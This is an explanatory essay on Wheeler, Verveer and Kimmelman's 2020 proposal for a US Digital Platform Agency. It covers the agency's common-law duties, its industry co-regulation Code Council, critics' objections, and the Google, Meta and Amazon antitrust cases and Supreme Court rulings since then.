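# The Digital Platform Agency: Wheeler, Verveer and Kimmelman's proposal for a new US regulator

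## Why the authors wanted a new agency and not only antitrust

The Digital Platform Agency is a proposed federal regulator for the dominant online platforms in the United States, such as Google, Facebook, Amazon and Apple. Tom Wheeler, Phil Verveer and Gene Kimmelman, all former officials, published the plan in August 2020 in *New Digital Realities; New Oversight Solutions in the U.S.*, a discussion paper from Harvard's Shorenstein Center. They asked Congress to create an independent agency that would hold platforms to two common-law duties, a duty of care and a duty to deal. Industry and public representatives would help draft the rules. Congress has not created the agency, though members have since introduced bills for similar bodies.

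In 2020 the obvious tool against these companies was antitrust, the law against monopolizing markets and against mergers that reduce competition. The Department of Justice (DOJ) was about to sue Google. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the DOJ and also polices deceptive business practices, was about to sue Facebook. So the authors had to explain why those lawsuits would not be enough and why the US needed another agency in addition to the FTC.

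### The authors and their forerunners

Each author had worked with the tools he was criticizing. Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcast networks, from 2013 to 2017. At a Brookings Institution debate he moderated in September 2020, *Could a New Digital Platform Agency Protect Consumers from Big Tech?*, he recalled having to apply old statutes and industrial-era procedures to digital businesses. Verveer was the first lead counsel in the government suit that led to the breakup of AT&T, the national telephone monopoly. Kimmelman had worked on antitrust in the Senate and at the DOJ, and as an advocate at Consumers Union and Public Knowledge. Axios described all three as Democrats in *Former government officials argue for a new tech agency*, and Wheeler openly hoped that a new administration would take up the idea.

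Others had proposed a platform regulator before Wheeler, Verveer and Kimmelman. Harold Feld's *The Case for the Digital Platform Act* (2019), with a foreword by Wheeler, calls for continuous federal oversight, either by a new agency or by an existing one with much wider jurisdiction. Feld measures a platform's dominance by the "cost of exclusion", which is what a business or person loses when the platform shuts them out. He wanted antitrust law to stay in force alongside the regulator. In the same year, a committee at the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, led by the Yale economist Fiona Scott Morton, recommended both tougher antitrust enforcement and a new Digital Authority. A British panel led by Jason Furman, formerly President Obama's chief economic adviser, called for a Digital Markets Unit.

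*Key Elements and Functions of a New Digital Regulatory Agency*, the later of two papers Kimmelman had written alone, argues that antitrust mostly maintains existing competition, while a regulator could promote competition where little remains. This distinction underlies the joint proposal.

The agreement among these works is some evidence for their shared view, but the works are not independent, since Furman commented on the 2020 paper and Scott Morton spoke in favor of the proposal at the Brookings debate.

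### Do platform markets correct themselves?

The authors argue that platform markets tend to become dominated by one firm. A social network is worth more to each user the more people are on it, so a newcomer with few users has little to offer even if its product is better. Serving one more user costs the incumbent almost nothing. The incumbent also uses data from each user to improve its product and its ad targeting, which attracts more users and advertisers.

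Wheeler and colleagues also quote at length the Stigler committee's argument that a monopolist can buy a promising entrant. A monopoly usually earns more than two competitors would together, so both owners can gain from the sale while the public loses. According to the Furman panel, the five largest firms had made over 400 acquisitions in ten years, and no competition authority had blocked any of them.

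Adam Thierer and Trace Mitchell of the Mercatus Center at George Mason University rejected the proposal's premise in *No New Tech Bureaucracy*, published by RealClearPolicy. They noted that Friendster lost to Myspace and Myspace to Facebook, just as AOL lost to Yahoo and Yahoo to Google. They also cited the proposal's own figures, which show that four of the five most valuable companies of 2000 had given way by 2019 to companies such as Apple, Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet. That looks more like turnover than entrenchment.

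Leslie Overton, a former DOJ antitrust official and a partner at the law firm Axinn, also brought up Myspace at the Brookings debate. Wheeler answered that Facebook had won with a better product at a time when that was enough. Advertisers now pay to reach targeted users, and a new network with 100 million members would still lack the data to offer the same targeting as Facebook. Scott Morton remarked that people who call the industry dynamic keep citing a decade-old example.

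That was a fair reply in 2020. The list of most valuable companies changes as industries rise and fall, but one firm can still dominate search for two decades. However, Wheeler also predicted that Facebook would keep its position, and a court has since found that it did not.

Both outside commentators disclosed business interests. Overton spoke for herself but said that Axinn's clients included Google. Scott Morton did expert-witness consulting for Apple and Amazon. The two disclosures do not deserve quite the same weight, because Overton's position suited Google, while Scott Morton was arguing for a regulator that Kimmelman expected to cover both Apple and Amazon.

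### Slow cases, uncertain remedies

Antitrust mostly works ex post, meaning the government sues after the harm has begun. The authors wanted ex ante rules, which apply beforehand, because litigation is so slow. By Verveer's count, the AT&T case took seven and a half years from complaint to settlement, and the settlement took effect more than nine years after the complaint. The Microsoft case ran from 1998 to 2002 by the narrowest count, but it took fourteen years if measured from the first FTC investigation in 1990 to a court's final approval of the settlement in 2004. The government sued American Express in October 2010 and lost in June 2018. That was the first antitrust claim about a two-sided platform to reach the Supreme Court. A two-sided platform is a business that serves two groups of customers at once, in this case shoppers and merchants.

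Winning an antitrust case may not repair the market either. The trial judge in *Microsoft* ordered a breakup, but an appeals court vacated the order, and the settlement restricted only the company's conduct. Microsoft's browser later declined, but so did the rivals the case was supposed to help, and Google's Chrome, released in 2008, took the market. Wheeler and colleagues cite this as evidence that courts are slow, but add that the suit informally made the industry more dynamic. Thierer and Mitchell could cite the same history to support their own view, since a newcomer displaced the dominant browser without a platform regulator.

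The authors most wanted to make dominant platforms share data or connect with their rivals. Antitrust law once offered this remedy under the "essential facilities" doctrine. In 1912 the Supreme Court required the owners of a railroad bridge over the Mississippi to let competing railroads use it on reasonable terms. Under such an order, someone has to keep deciding what terms are reasonable. In *Trinko*, a 2004 case about rivals' access to Verizon's telephone network, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the Court that enforced sharing makes antitrust courts act as "central planners", a role for which they are ill suited. The authors thought most of the current justices would agree.

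In 1990 Phillip Areeda, perhaps the doctrine's most influential academic critic, had argued more carefully that a court should not order access it cannot supervise, but that such an order may be practical where a regulator already controls the terms of dealing. His example was *Otter Tail*, a 1973 case about electric power lines. Much of the authors' legal argument rests on this passage. If the trouble with access remedies is that judges make poor administrators, creating an agency to administer them largely solves the problem and makes antitrust more useful.

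But *Trinko* also suggests that a new agency could weaken the antitrust law it was meant to support. The Court declined to extend antitrust duties to Verizon partly because regulators were already overseeing access to its network, and a judge could reason the same way about Google once a platform agency existed. To prevent this, the authors asked Congress to write the statute so that it would not displace antitrust "explicitly or by implication".

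Overton doubted that antitrust was so weak, since the enforcement agencies had invested in litigation and in monitoring settlements. Overton also argued that a regulator would face delays too, because companies can challenge rules in court. Kimmelman conceded the point about delay at Brookings but replied that even when a rule is contested, market participants know what standard to expect. He also pointed out that the FCC had worked on connecting rival telephone companies throughout the DOJ's litigation against AT&T.

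Wheeler's own record gives Overton's objection some force. The FCC adopted its Open Internet rules under Wheeler in 2015, and an appeals court upheld them in 2016. The rules came through the courts faster than any of the antitrust cases above, but Wheeler's successors had repealed them by early 2018, after only about three years.

The argument about speed rests on a disagreement about which mistakes do more harm. Thierer and Mitchell call waiting for harm before acting "a feature, not a bug" because it lets entrepreneurs try things without asking permission. Overton cited a Brookings estimate from the 1960s that federal regulation of railroads was costing consumers at least $500 million a year. Wheeler dismissed the old study and asked what two decades without oversight of platforms had cost. Scott Morton, more carefully, said that regulation may raise or lower prices and may slow or speed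 up innovation, so an honest account has to include both benefits and harms, but nobody at the debate gave such an account for platforms.

### Why not enlarge the FTC?

Wheeler and colleagues opposed giving the job of regulating digital platforms to the FTC for three reasons. First, the FTC would bring its existing law with it, including a 1980 statute that limits its rule-making and decades of precedent from a slower-moving economy. Second, they thought the agency was stretched, because besides antitrust it was already responsible for product labels, funeral homes and robocalls. Third, they wanted a regulator with "digital DNA", meaning computer scientists on the staff and commissioners who had managed digital businesses, instead of the usual former congressional aides. They cited the FCC as a precedent, because Congress had first given communications to the railroad regulator, the Interstate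 Commerce Commission, and then decided that the technology needed its own specialists.

Lawrence Spiwak, president of the Phoenix Center, a policy institute, criticized this part of the proposal in *A Poor Case for a "Digital Platform Agency"* (2021). He asked why the president and the Senate would choose better commissioners for the new agency than they do for the FTC. If they can choose better, then better appointments would fix the FTC too; if they cannot, the new agency would lose its digital DNA once seats were given out as political favors. He added that the agency would develop its own precedents and habits in time. Spiwak preferred to give the DOJ and the FTC larger budgets and closer attention from Congress.

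The authors had no good answer to the concern about appointments. At Brookings, Verveer called expert staffing an "aspiration" and said only time would tell. Calling for bigger budgets instead of a new agency is a weaker objection. More money would relieve a stretched agency and might speed up its cases, but it would not let anyone set rules before harm occurs.

A member of the Brookings audience raised a middle course in which the FTC would convene companies and the public to write codes of conduct, then enforce the codes against the companies that adopted them. Kimmelman said that the FTC had tried this and often failed, mainly because of "the lack of a big stick". Spiwak replied that the FTC has several big sticks, including the power to refer criminal cases to the DOJ, and could enforce the codes under its existing authority over unfair and deceptive practices.

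The retort mostly fails to address Kimmelman's complaint about the FTC's limited rule-making power. The FTC can punish a company for breaking a promise to follow a code, but it can't use that power against a company that never signed. As Kimmelman said, the FTC would need a new statute to impose a code on unwilling firms.

With such a statute, the two sides are much closer. Verveer told the audience that reforming an existing agency was "certainly possible". Kimmelman was willing to leave the choice to Congress, and explained that choosing an agency at the outset would have set the agencies and their committees fighting. The authors firmly hold that someone must have the power to write platform rules in advance. Their case for a new agency rests mostly on a judgment about institutional culture, and they could give up that part of the proposal more easily.

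### The lawsuits since 2020

The FTC sued Facebook, now Meta, in December 2020 over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025. The FTC had to prove that Meta held monopoly power at the time of the ruling, not just in the past, and Boasberg found that Meta now competed with TikTok and YouTube. The FTC has appealed (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026). *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that Meta told the appeals court that friends' posts make up less than 15% of Facebook's feed and 5% of Instagram's.

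This case supports Thierer and Mitchell's view of the market and the authors' view of the courts. TikTok managed to compete with Meta, which Wheeler thought a newcomer could hardly do, although Meta changed its product and kept its audience, unlike Myspace. But during five years of litigation, the market changed so much that the complaint no longer fit it, much as the authors had warned. An ex ante rule on acquisitions or interoperability could have applied during those years. It is harder to say whether such a rule would have helped consumers, since competition arrived anyway.

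So far, the Amazon case is evidence only about the speed of antitrust litigation. The FTC sued in September 2023, and the court set the trial for February 2027.

The government has won twice against Google on liability, which supports Overton because the existing statutes did reach a dominant platform. It has had less success on remedies. The DOJ and several states sued over Google's advertising technology in 2023 and won in April 2025. They wanted Google to sell its ad exchange and the software publishers use to offer advertising space, as Montoya (2026) recounts in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies*. On September 2, 2026, Judge Leonie Brinkema ordered Google to change its conduct but did not order a sale. She called divestiture "neither realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*.

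Macpherson (2026), policy director at Kimmelman's former organization, Public Knowledge, expects Google's dominance to continue despite the order (*The Google Ad Tech Remedies Matter to You, Too*). The DOJ praised the remedy but left room to appeal, Law360 reported in *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

The DOJ filed the search case earlier, in October 2020. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly, but in September 2025 he refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complains that two judges have found violations without breaking up Google. Vaheesan works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs for the government in both cases. Google is appealing the verdict. The enforcers are appealing Mehta's decision to let Google keep sharing advertising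 revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The DOJ and Google asked for argument as soon as December 9, 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*), more than six years after the case was filed.

The proposed agency was never meant to break up companies, so the absence of a breakup is poor evidence for it. Kimmelman's earlier design left questions of ownership to antitrust. The kind of remedy the judges chose supports the proposal better. Mehta ordered Google to share some search data with competitors, so at least one court was more willing to compel access than the authors had feared after *Trinko*. But such an order needs continuing supervision, and Mehta had to provide for a technical committee to help. By October 2026 Google was back before the trial court, accusing the enforcers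 of demanding measures beyond the scope of the order, as Law360 reported in *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. Areeda did not want judges to settle such disputes, but a federal judge is now doing so with a committee's help.

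## What the agency could require, of whom, and on what legal footing

The 2020 proposal called for the agency to monitor important platforms under court orders, work that the committee helping Judge Mehta now does. Most of the agency's work, though, would come from a new statute setting out two general duties, which the agency would turn into rules for particular activities.

Wheeler, Verveer and Kimmelman proposed that the agency use "risk management" instead of "utility regulation", the older style of oversight. A utility regulator monitors costs and prices, sets technical standards, and may have to approve a new service before a company can sell it. Under risk management, the agency would identify a harmful result and mostly leave the company to decide how to prevent it.

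Wheeler, Verveer and Kimmelman believe detailed control suited slower technologies. They cite the Stanford economist Paul David, who found that factories did not reach 50% electrification until four decades after the first central power station opened. A regulator with that much time can write specifications, but they doubt that anyone could do so for software that changes every few weeks.

### Two duties from the common law

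Both duties come from the common law, the body of rules that judges develop by deciding cases. Under the duty of care, anyone who provides a product or service must try to foresee the harm it may do and reduce it. Railroads, for example, had to anticipate that hot cinders from their locomotives' smokestacks could set fire to barns and hayricks along the line. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), Judge Benjamin Cardozo of New York's highest court held that Buick had a duty to make a car carefully even though another company had made its defective wooden wheel. By the same reasoning, a platform could not excuse a data leak by blaming a supplier's faulty code.

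Courts usually applied this duty after a fire or crash, when the victim sued. Federal auto safety regulation, which Wheeler, Verveer and Kimmelman cite, writes the same duty into rules that apply before any harm occurs.

The duty to deal obliges a business that controls an essential service to offer it to everyone impartially. A ferry operator had to carry whoever wanted to cross the river, and a tavern owner had to feed hungry travelers. Some scholars trace the duty to the Black Death, though Wheeler and colleagues acknowledge that others disagree. Congress adopted the same principle in the Pacific Telegraph Act of 1860, which required telegraph operators to accept messages from any person or connecting line and send them in the order they arrived. Telephone companies later came under similar rules.

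For a dominant platform, Wheeler, Verveer and Kimmelman thought the duty should mean open technical interfaces, free movement of data between services, and limits on self-preferencing. Self-preferencing means using control of a market to favor one's own products there. For example, an online marketplace might study its retailers' sales figures and launch its own versions of whatever sells best.

### Which companies the duties would bind

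The duty of care would apply widely, because platforms of every size can mishandle personal data, though Wheeler, Verveer and Kimmelman wanted the agency to avoid burdening small firms. The duty to deal would apply only to "systemically important" platforms, meaning those that dominate a market or provide something society can't easily do without.

In a footnote, Wheeler, Verveer and Kimmelman quote a 1927 article by the legal scholar Norman Arterburn. He thought the duty of care stayed with the same people whatever the state of the economy, while the duty to serve fell on whichever trades the public most depended on at the time. On this view, a search engine could become subject to the duty to deal as people grew dependent on it, and be released from it if strong rivals appeared.

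The main sign of systemic importance is bottleneck power, a term borrowed from the Stigler committee. A company has this power when most consumers in a market rely on it alone and other businesses can't afford to reach them any other way. For example, if nearly all owners of a certain phone get their apps from its maker's store, a developer who loses access to that store loses those customers, however many other app stores exist. Habit, default settings and product designs that make switching hard can all create this dependence.

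The agency would write the criteria and choose the companies itself. Wheeler, Verveer and Kimmelman took as their model the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, under which a systemically important company "need not be massive" if its failure could cripple the system around it. But the agency would need quite different tests, because regulators single out a bank when its failure would hurt others, and a dominant platform can do harm while thriving.

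### Moving to a rival network

The nearest precedent for letting users move years of posts and a list of contacts from Facebook to a smaller network is phone-number portability. In 2003 the FCC began letting mobile customers keep their numbers when they changed carriers. Portability required phone companies to re-engineer networks and databases to make the handoff quick. Wheeler and colleagues quote two scholars, William Rogerson and Howard Shelanski, who report a wide belief that the mobile rule increased competition.

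Under the duty to deal, Facebook would have to offer a common programming interface, a standard way for companies' software to exchange data. With a user's permission, a rival could then promptly fetch that user's posts and contacts. Facebook would also have to disclose what data it gathers and how it uses them. Under the duty of care, the companies would have to protect the data during the transfer and from unauthorized access afterwards. The user could also have the data deleted from Facebook's servers.

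The two duties conflict because a contact list, unlike a phone number, is about other people. The posts may include photographs of friends and comments they wrote, and those friends may never have agreed to give anything to the new network. Transferring more data helps competition and the user who is leaving, but taking strict care of the friends' data would mean withholding much of what makes the transfer worthwhile. Facebook would also have a commercial reason to exaggerate the danger to the friends.

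Wheeler, Verveer and Kimmelman recognize that the agency would have to tell reasonable privacy and security requirements apart from excuses for shutting out competitors. But they give no rule for data about a user's friends, only their opinion that a specialized agency would be well placed to balance privacy and competition. One compromise would be to transfer only those contacts who had agreed to it, but a new network would then receive few contacts at the start, when it needs them most.

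Stanley Besen, whose 2020 article on competition and data the proposal quotes at length, noted that any data-sharing rule must also settle which data a company must share, how often, at what level of aggregation, through which technical standards, and at what price, if any. Telephone companies only had to complete one another's calls, yet even they could disagree over where their networks should connect, how good the connection should be and what it should cost.

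Besen's list is hard to reconcile with the promise of risk management, because an agency that sets technical standards and prices for access does much of what a utility regulator did. "Light-touch" is a poor description of such regulation for the companies bound by the duty to deal, although Wheeler, Verveer and Kimmelman could reply that there would be only a few of them and that Facebook would stay free to design the rest of its service. The duty of care fits risk management better, since the agency can require companies to keep data secure without specifying the software.

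### The commission and its powers

Three commissioners would run the agency, each nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. They would serve staggered five-year terms, and no more than two could belong to the same party. One would chair the commission and act as its chief executive.

Wheeler and colleagues would give the agency most of the usual regulatory powers. It could write rules, subpoena documents and testimony, issue injunctions, levy fines, and penalize anyone who gave it inadequate or inaccurate information. It would follow the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how federal agencies make rules and decide cases. It would also use machine learning in its investigations, because staff inspecting automated platforms by hand would be looking at them "through a straw".

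People and businesses who believed a platform had harmed them by breaking the new law could bring their own claims within three years, either before the agency or in federal court.

The FTC and the DOJ would keep their existing work. The new agency would advise both on mergers and investigations involving important platforms, but the FTC and the DOJ would still decide whether to challenge a merger.

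### Spiwak's objections

Spiwak asks why Congress should codify duties that the common law supposedly already imposes. He argues that modern courts have largely abandoned the duty to deal. In 2020 a federal appeals court ruled for the chipmaker Qualcomm, holding that a company generally has no antitrust duty to deal with rivals on the terms they prefer. The one exception, from the 1985 Supreme Court case *Aspen Skiing*, applies only if the company ended a voluntary and profitable arrangement, its only conceivable purpose was to give up short-term benefits for higher profits after excluding the competition, and it still sells the same product to similar customers. A new social network that never had an arrangement with Facebook could not meet this test.

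Spiwak describes antitrust law correctly, but his point doesn't defeat the proposal. Wheeler and colleagues themselves wrote that antitrust law "only sparingly adopts the duty to deal", and gave this as a reason for Congress to act. The courts' narrow reading of the Sherman Act doesn't prevent Congress from passing another statute, as it did for the telegraph.

He has a better case against Wheeler, Verveer and Kimmelman's description of their plan as a "simple restoration" of old standards. A ferry operator only had to carry passengers, and did not have to help a competing ferry attract them. The telegraph law is a closer precedent because it covered connecting lines, and it was an act of Congress.

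Spiwak's second complaint is that an agency free to decide which companies are systemically important would in effect set the limits of its own authority. He feared it would extend to broadband providers such as AT&T and Comcast, which the FCC had called gatekeepers in 2015. His fear is plausible, since being a household's only internet provider fits the definition of bottleneck power rather well. Wheeler, Verveer and Kimmelman did say that the agency should not duplicate the work of other regulators, so the FCC would presumably keep the broadband companies, but that is only a statement of intent, and a court would want a definition. Congress could meet most of the objection by writing thresholds into the law, such as a minimum number of users, though this would give the agency less flexibility.

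Spiwak also argued that nobody can estimate the costs and benefits of a duty without knowing its limits. Wheeler, Verveer and Kimmelman had asked Congress to make the obligations "as general and flexible as circumstances permit". They could reply that the agency would turn each duty into specific codes, and economists could estimate the cost of each code before it took effect. Those estimates would help a company facing a particular code, but they would come too late for members of Congress, who would have to vote on the statute before any code existed.

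He added that the call for data sharing ignores intellectual property. In the Facebook example, the user's own posts raise few such problems, but a company could claim rights in records it compiled of what users click on.

Spiwak objects to the private lawsuits because a competitor who would lose under *Aspen Skiing* could sue under the new statute instead, bypassing the limits that courts have placed on antitrust. Wheeler, Verveer and Kimmelman could fairly answer that Congress would be creating this easier route on purpose. But private suits are hard to reconcile with their own argument for an agency, which relies on Areeda's warning that judges should not supervise access. Any plaintiff could take an access dispute to a judge, and two courts could set different terms for the same interface while the agency was still working on a code. Congress could avoid most of this conflict by allowing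 private suits only over codes already in force, so that judges would apply terms the agency had settled.

### Loper Bright and the flexible statute

When the authors and Spiwak were writing, courts still followed *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision on how to treat an agency's reading of a statute. As the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* explains, a court first asked whether Congress had settled the specific question. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency, even if the judges would have chosen another. In *Loper Bright* (2024) the Supreme Court ended this deference, and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means.

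Congress might give users a right to move their data without saying whether that right covers comments written by their friends. Under *Chevron*, courts would have accepted the agency's answer if it was reasonable. Today a court would choose the reading it thought best, and the agency could not easily revise that reading as technology changed.

Congress can still keep the law flexible, because the Court recognized in *Loper Bright* that the best reading of a statute may be that it gives an agency discretion. Congress can expressly ask an agency to define a term or fill in the details of a scheme, or it can use a word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group, describes a September 2025 case in which a federal appeals court upheld a penalty of nearly $47 million that the FCC had imposed on Verizon under the confidentiality provisions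 of the Communications Act. The court did so after finding that Congress had delegated some discretion to the FCC. The ruling is encouraging for the duty of care, which would also protect customers' information, but one appeals court decision is weak evidence of how courts would treat a new statute.

A law that only announced a "duty of care" would therefore be risky. A safer law would direct the agency to define by rule what reasonable care requires. *Loper Bright* also partly addresses Spiwak's worry about the agency's reach, because a judge would make the final decision on whether Comcast is a "digital platform", unless Congress gave that question to the agency too.

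### Trump v. Slaughter and the agency's independence

Wheeler, Verveer and Kimmelman wanted an independent agency. In 2020 this usually meant that the president could dismiss a commissioner only for a cause named in the statute, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court had allowed this protection for the FTC in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), reasoning that the FTC's work was mainly legislative and judicial rather than executive.

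In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the trial court but lost 6-3 in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), which overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to remove anyone who exercises it on his behalf. The FTC exercises that power when it makes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies in federal court. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) called the ruling a major expansion of presidential control.

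The proposed agency would also make binding rules and decide cases, so a clause protecting its commissioners from removal would almost certainly fail. The Court did uphold such protection for Federal Reserve governors on the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, because of the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). A new platform regulator would have no such tradition.

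The rest of the statute would probably survive. Roberts noted that in earlier cases the Supreme Court had struck out the invalid removal clause and left the agency in place. But a five-year term would no longer protect a commissioner who displeased the president, and the limit of two commissioners from one party would matter much less. If two commissioners were enough to act, a president could fire the only member from the other party and the agency could still operate. At the FTC, the firings ended an even split between the parties.

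Roberts argued that independence never took politics out of these agencies. He wrote that officials whom the president can't dismiss often become more subservient to Congress, and that voters can't tell whom to blame. His concern about accountability is serious, but a president who controlled the agency could go easy on a social network that helped him politically and threaten one that did not. Spiwak had favored the FTC partly because he thought partisan politics was less likely to drive its decisions, but the president can now dismiss its commissioners at will too.

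Congress could still make it harder for a president to take over a commission. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum, or more than a simple majority, before an agency can act. In a commission of three, all three members would have to be present and agree. A president who fired the minority member would then halt the agency until the Senate confirmed a successor. But any one commissioner could also block a rule, and a president who wanted no regulation could prevent it by leaving a seat empty. These would be serious drawbacks for an agency designed to act quickly.

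In a concurring opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch asked whether Congress would have given independent agencies so much power had it known that presidents would come to control them. Congress can consider that question before it delegates any power to a platform agency. The two rulings make the statute hard to draft. After *Loper Bright*, the surest way to keep the duties flexible is to give the agency broad and explicit discretion, but after *Slaughter* the president would control how the agency used it. Congress could limit that discretion by stating in the law which companies must open their networks and which data a user may take to a rival, but this would bring back some of the rigidity that Wheeler, Verveer and Kimmelman were trying to avoid.

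## How industry would help write the rules, and whether it would capture them

Wheeler, Verveer and Kimmelman proposed a form of supervised co-regulation, in which industry and public representatives would draft most of the binding rules and the agency could amend them, reject them or write its own. *A New Approach to Regulation* (2020), an appendix to their paper, sets out the procedure.

Technology companies complain that detailed rules are too rigid and broad principles too uncertain. Wheeler and colleagues point out that accepting both complaints would leave no regulation at all. Their way around this is a standing body of experts, which could write fairly specific rules and revise them as the technology changed.

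### The Code Council

Half the members of the Code Council would come from industry and half would represent the public. They would serve three-year terms, with a third of the seats turning over each year. The chair would alternate annually between an industry member and a public member. Members would need expertise in digital technology and its economic and social effects. The council would meet at least monthly, debate in public and use the agency's professional staff.

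Each council member would owe "unbiased, faithful service", as industry representatives do when they join US delegations to international conferences. The comparison is a little optimistic, because a telephone company and the US government often want the same things from other countries, while a Facebook executive on the council would be helping to write rules for Facebook.

The council could only recommend a behavioral code, which would not be binding until the agency adopted it. Industry would hold half the seats, so at a full meeting it could block a recommendation but would need at least one vote from the other half to pass one.

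Wheeler and colleagues don't say how many members the council would have or who would choose them. They also don't define "industry". Apple and a small app developer both seem to qualify, though they might want opposite rules for Apple's app store.

### A data-portability code, step by step

If a small social network wanted Facebook to let users take their posts and contacts elsewhere, it could petition for a code. The council or the agency could also propose one by majority vote. In each case, the agency would then vote on whether to start a consultation.

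The council would have up to six months to gather evidence and make a recommendation. Anyone with an interest could make a submission, which would become public. Facebook might raise concerns about the privacy of users' friends, while the small network might ask for transfers within minutes. The council would use this record to draft a code covering which data must move, in what format and how quickly. Members who thought the draft too weak could attach a minority report.

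The agency would then take public comments for up to three months. After reviewing the comments and the recommendation, the commissioners would vote to adopt the code, reject it or amend it line by line. They might keep the list of data, for example, but strike out a clause giving Facebook 30 days to complete each transfer. They would have to publish the reasons for their decision.

The council's work and the public comments would take nine months at most, but Wheeler and colleagues set no deadline for the agency's own review. That is a strange omission from a procedure designed to keep up with software, because a divided commission could leave a finished code unapproved for a year. Even after adoption, Facebook would need time to build the system, and it might sue first.

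### The agency's power to act alone

The agency could also bypass the council by voting, by majority, to publish its own proposal. It could take comments, including the council's, for up to six months. Except in urgent circumstances, it would have to wait at least six months before adopting the rule. It is hard to say which route would be quicker, because the agency would first need time to write the proposal.

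Wheeler and colleagues describe this power as both a failsafe and an incentive. The agency could still act if the council deadlocked or recommended a weak code, and a company that expects a rule anyway has good reason to help write a workable one. They thought responsible companies would often see the need for rules only under the threat of independent regulation.

The threat works only if companies believe it. After *Slaughter*, the president could dismiss the commissioners who would have to carry it out, so a company on good terms with the White House might prefer to wait and let the council deadlock.

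Spiwak thought the agency would have too much power and called the promised cooperation "mere window dressing". The agency would indeed have the final say on every code, but that power is also the public's main protection against a code written to suit the industry, which Spiwak feared too.

### Earlier codes written by industry

The oldest precedent Wheeler and colleagues cite dates from 1895, when sprinkler manufacturers and insurance companies met in Boston to address inconsistent sprinkler and pipe installations. They agreed on a common code and created the National Fire Protection Association. By 2020 the association had more than 275 codes and standards, on subjects from electrical wiring to safety matches, and governments had turned many of them into law.

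Experts would draft the Code Council's rules and government would enforce them, much as with fire codes. But the groups that helped write fire codes included powerful insurers, who wanted strict rules because they pay when buildings burn, and manufacturers, who could hope to sell more sprinklers. Facebook would have no such reason to want a strict portability code. Wheeler and colleagues concede that fire codes are "not an exact analog".

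Wheeler helped establish the mobile phone industry's Consumer Code for Wireless Service to show that the industry could oversee itself without regulation. The negotiations took "innumerable hours" because seeking consensus gave every participant a veto. Years later, as a regulator, he encouraged the companies to add a provision on unlocking paid-off phones so that customers could use them on a competing network. All the major companies honored the provision, but they were unhappy that some others did not. The wireless code shows that companies can write usable consumer rules, but it was voluntary, so a company could ignore it. The Code Council, by contrast, would decide by majority, and the agency could penalize a company that broke the resulting code.

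The electricity industry moved from voluntary to mandatory rules. In 1968 it formed the body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which issued voluntary policies for keeping the power on. In 2005, after the 2003 blackout in the Northeast, Congress passed a law calling for mandatory standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission chose NERC to develop and enforce them. NERC therefore has more power than the Code Council would have.

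Utilities also share an interest in reliability, because trouble on one part of the grid can spread to the rest, whereas a weak portability code would help Facebook and hurt its rivals. Wheeler and colleagues give no figures on whether outages became rarer under the mandatory standards, so NERC is better evidence that voluntary rules can fail than that co-regulation works.

The Code Council's procedure most closely resembles that of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees brokerage firms. FINRA files a proposed rule with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which takes public comments and decides whether the rule is consistent with the securities laws. But FINRA also examines brokerage firms and oversees arbitration between them and their customers. The Code Council would only draft codes, so it could not go easy on a company once a code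 was in force.

The Dodd-Frank Act required the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, to review the SEC's oversight of FINRA. In 2012 the GAO reported that this oversight had varied and needed strengthening, including in how the SEC examined FINRA's reviews of its own rules. A platform agency could become just as inattentive. Its power to amend a code line by line would be useful only if its staff read the code skeptically, and some of them would have helped the council write it.

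### Open Banking and Britain's digital markets law

Open Banking, a British program, is the closest precedent for data portability. It lets customers have their bank share their data with competing services. An earlier scheme failed because the industry resisted it, so in 2016 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, ordered the nine largest institutions to create and fund a body that would set common technical standards. A trustee appointed by the CMA oversaw the body and could take "proportionate and reasonable" steps to establish the standards.

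By mid-2020, 90 banks outside the order were following the standards so that they could take part. Nearly 200 outside providers were authorized to use the data, and 70 were operating. The European Union had told banks to share data but not how, and had no common standard for the interfaces. The comparison favors the British method, though Wheeler and colleagues got their participation figures from an interview with the trustee, who had an interest in the program's success. The figures are also for companies rather than customers, and the interfaces became widely usable only in late summer 2019, about three years after the order.

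Open Banking differs from the Code Council in two useful ways. The CMA had already decided that the banks must share data, so the industry body only had to work out how. The trustee could also settle technical questions without waiting for the banks to agree. The US agency could copy the first of these by deciding the main question itself and asking the council for technical standards.

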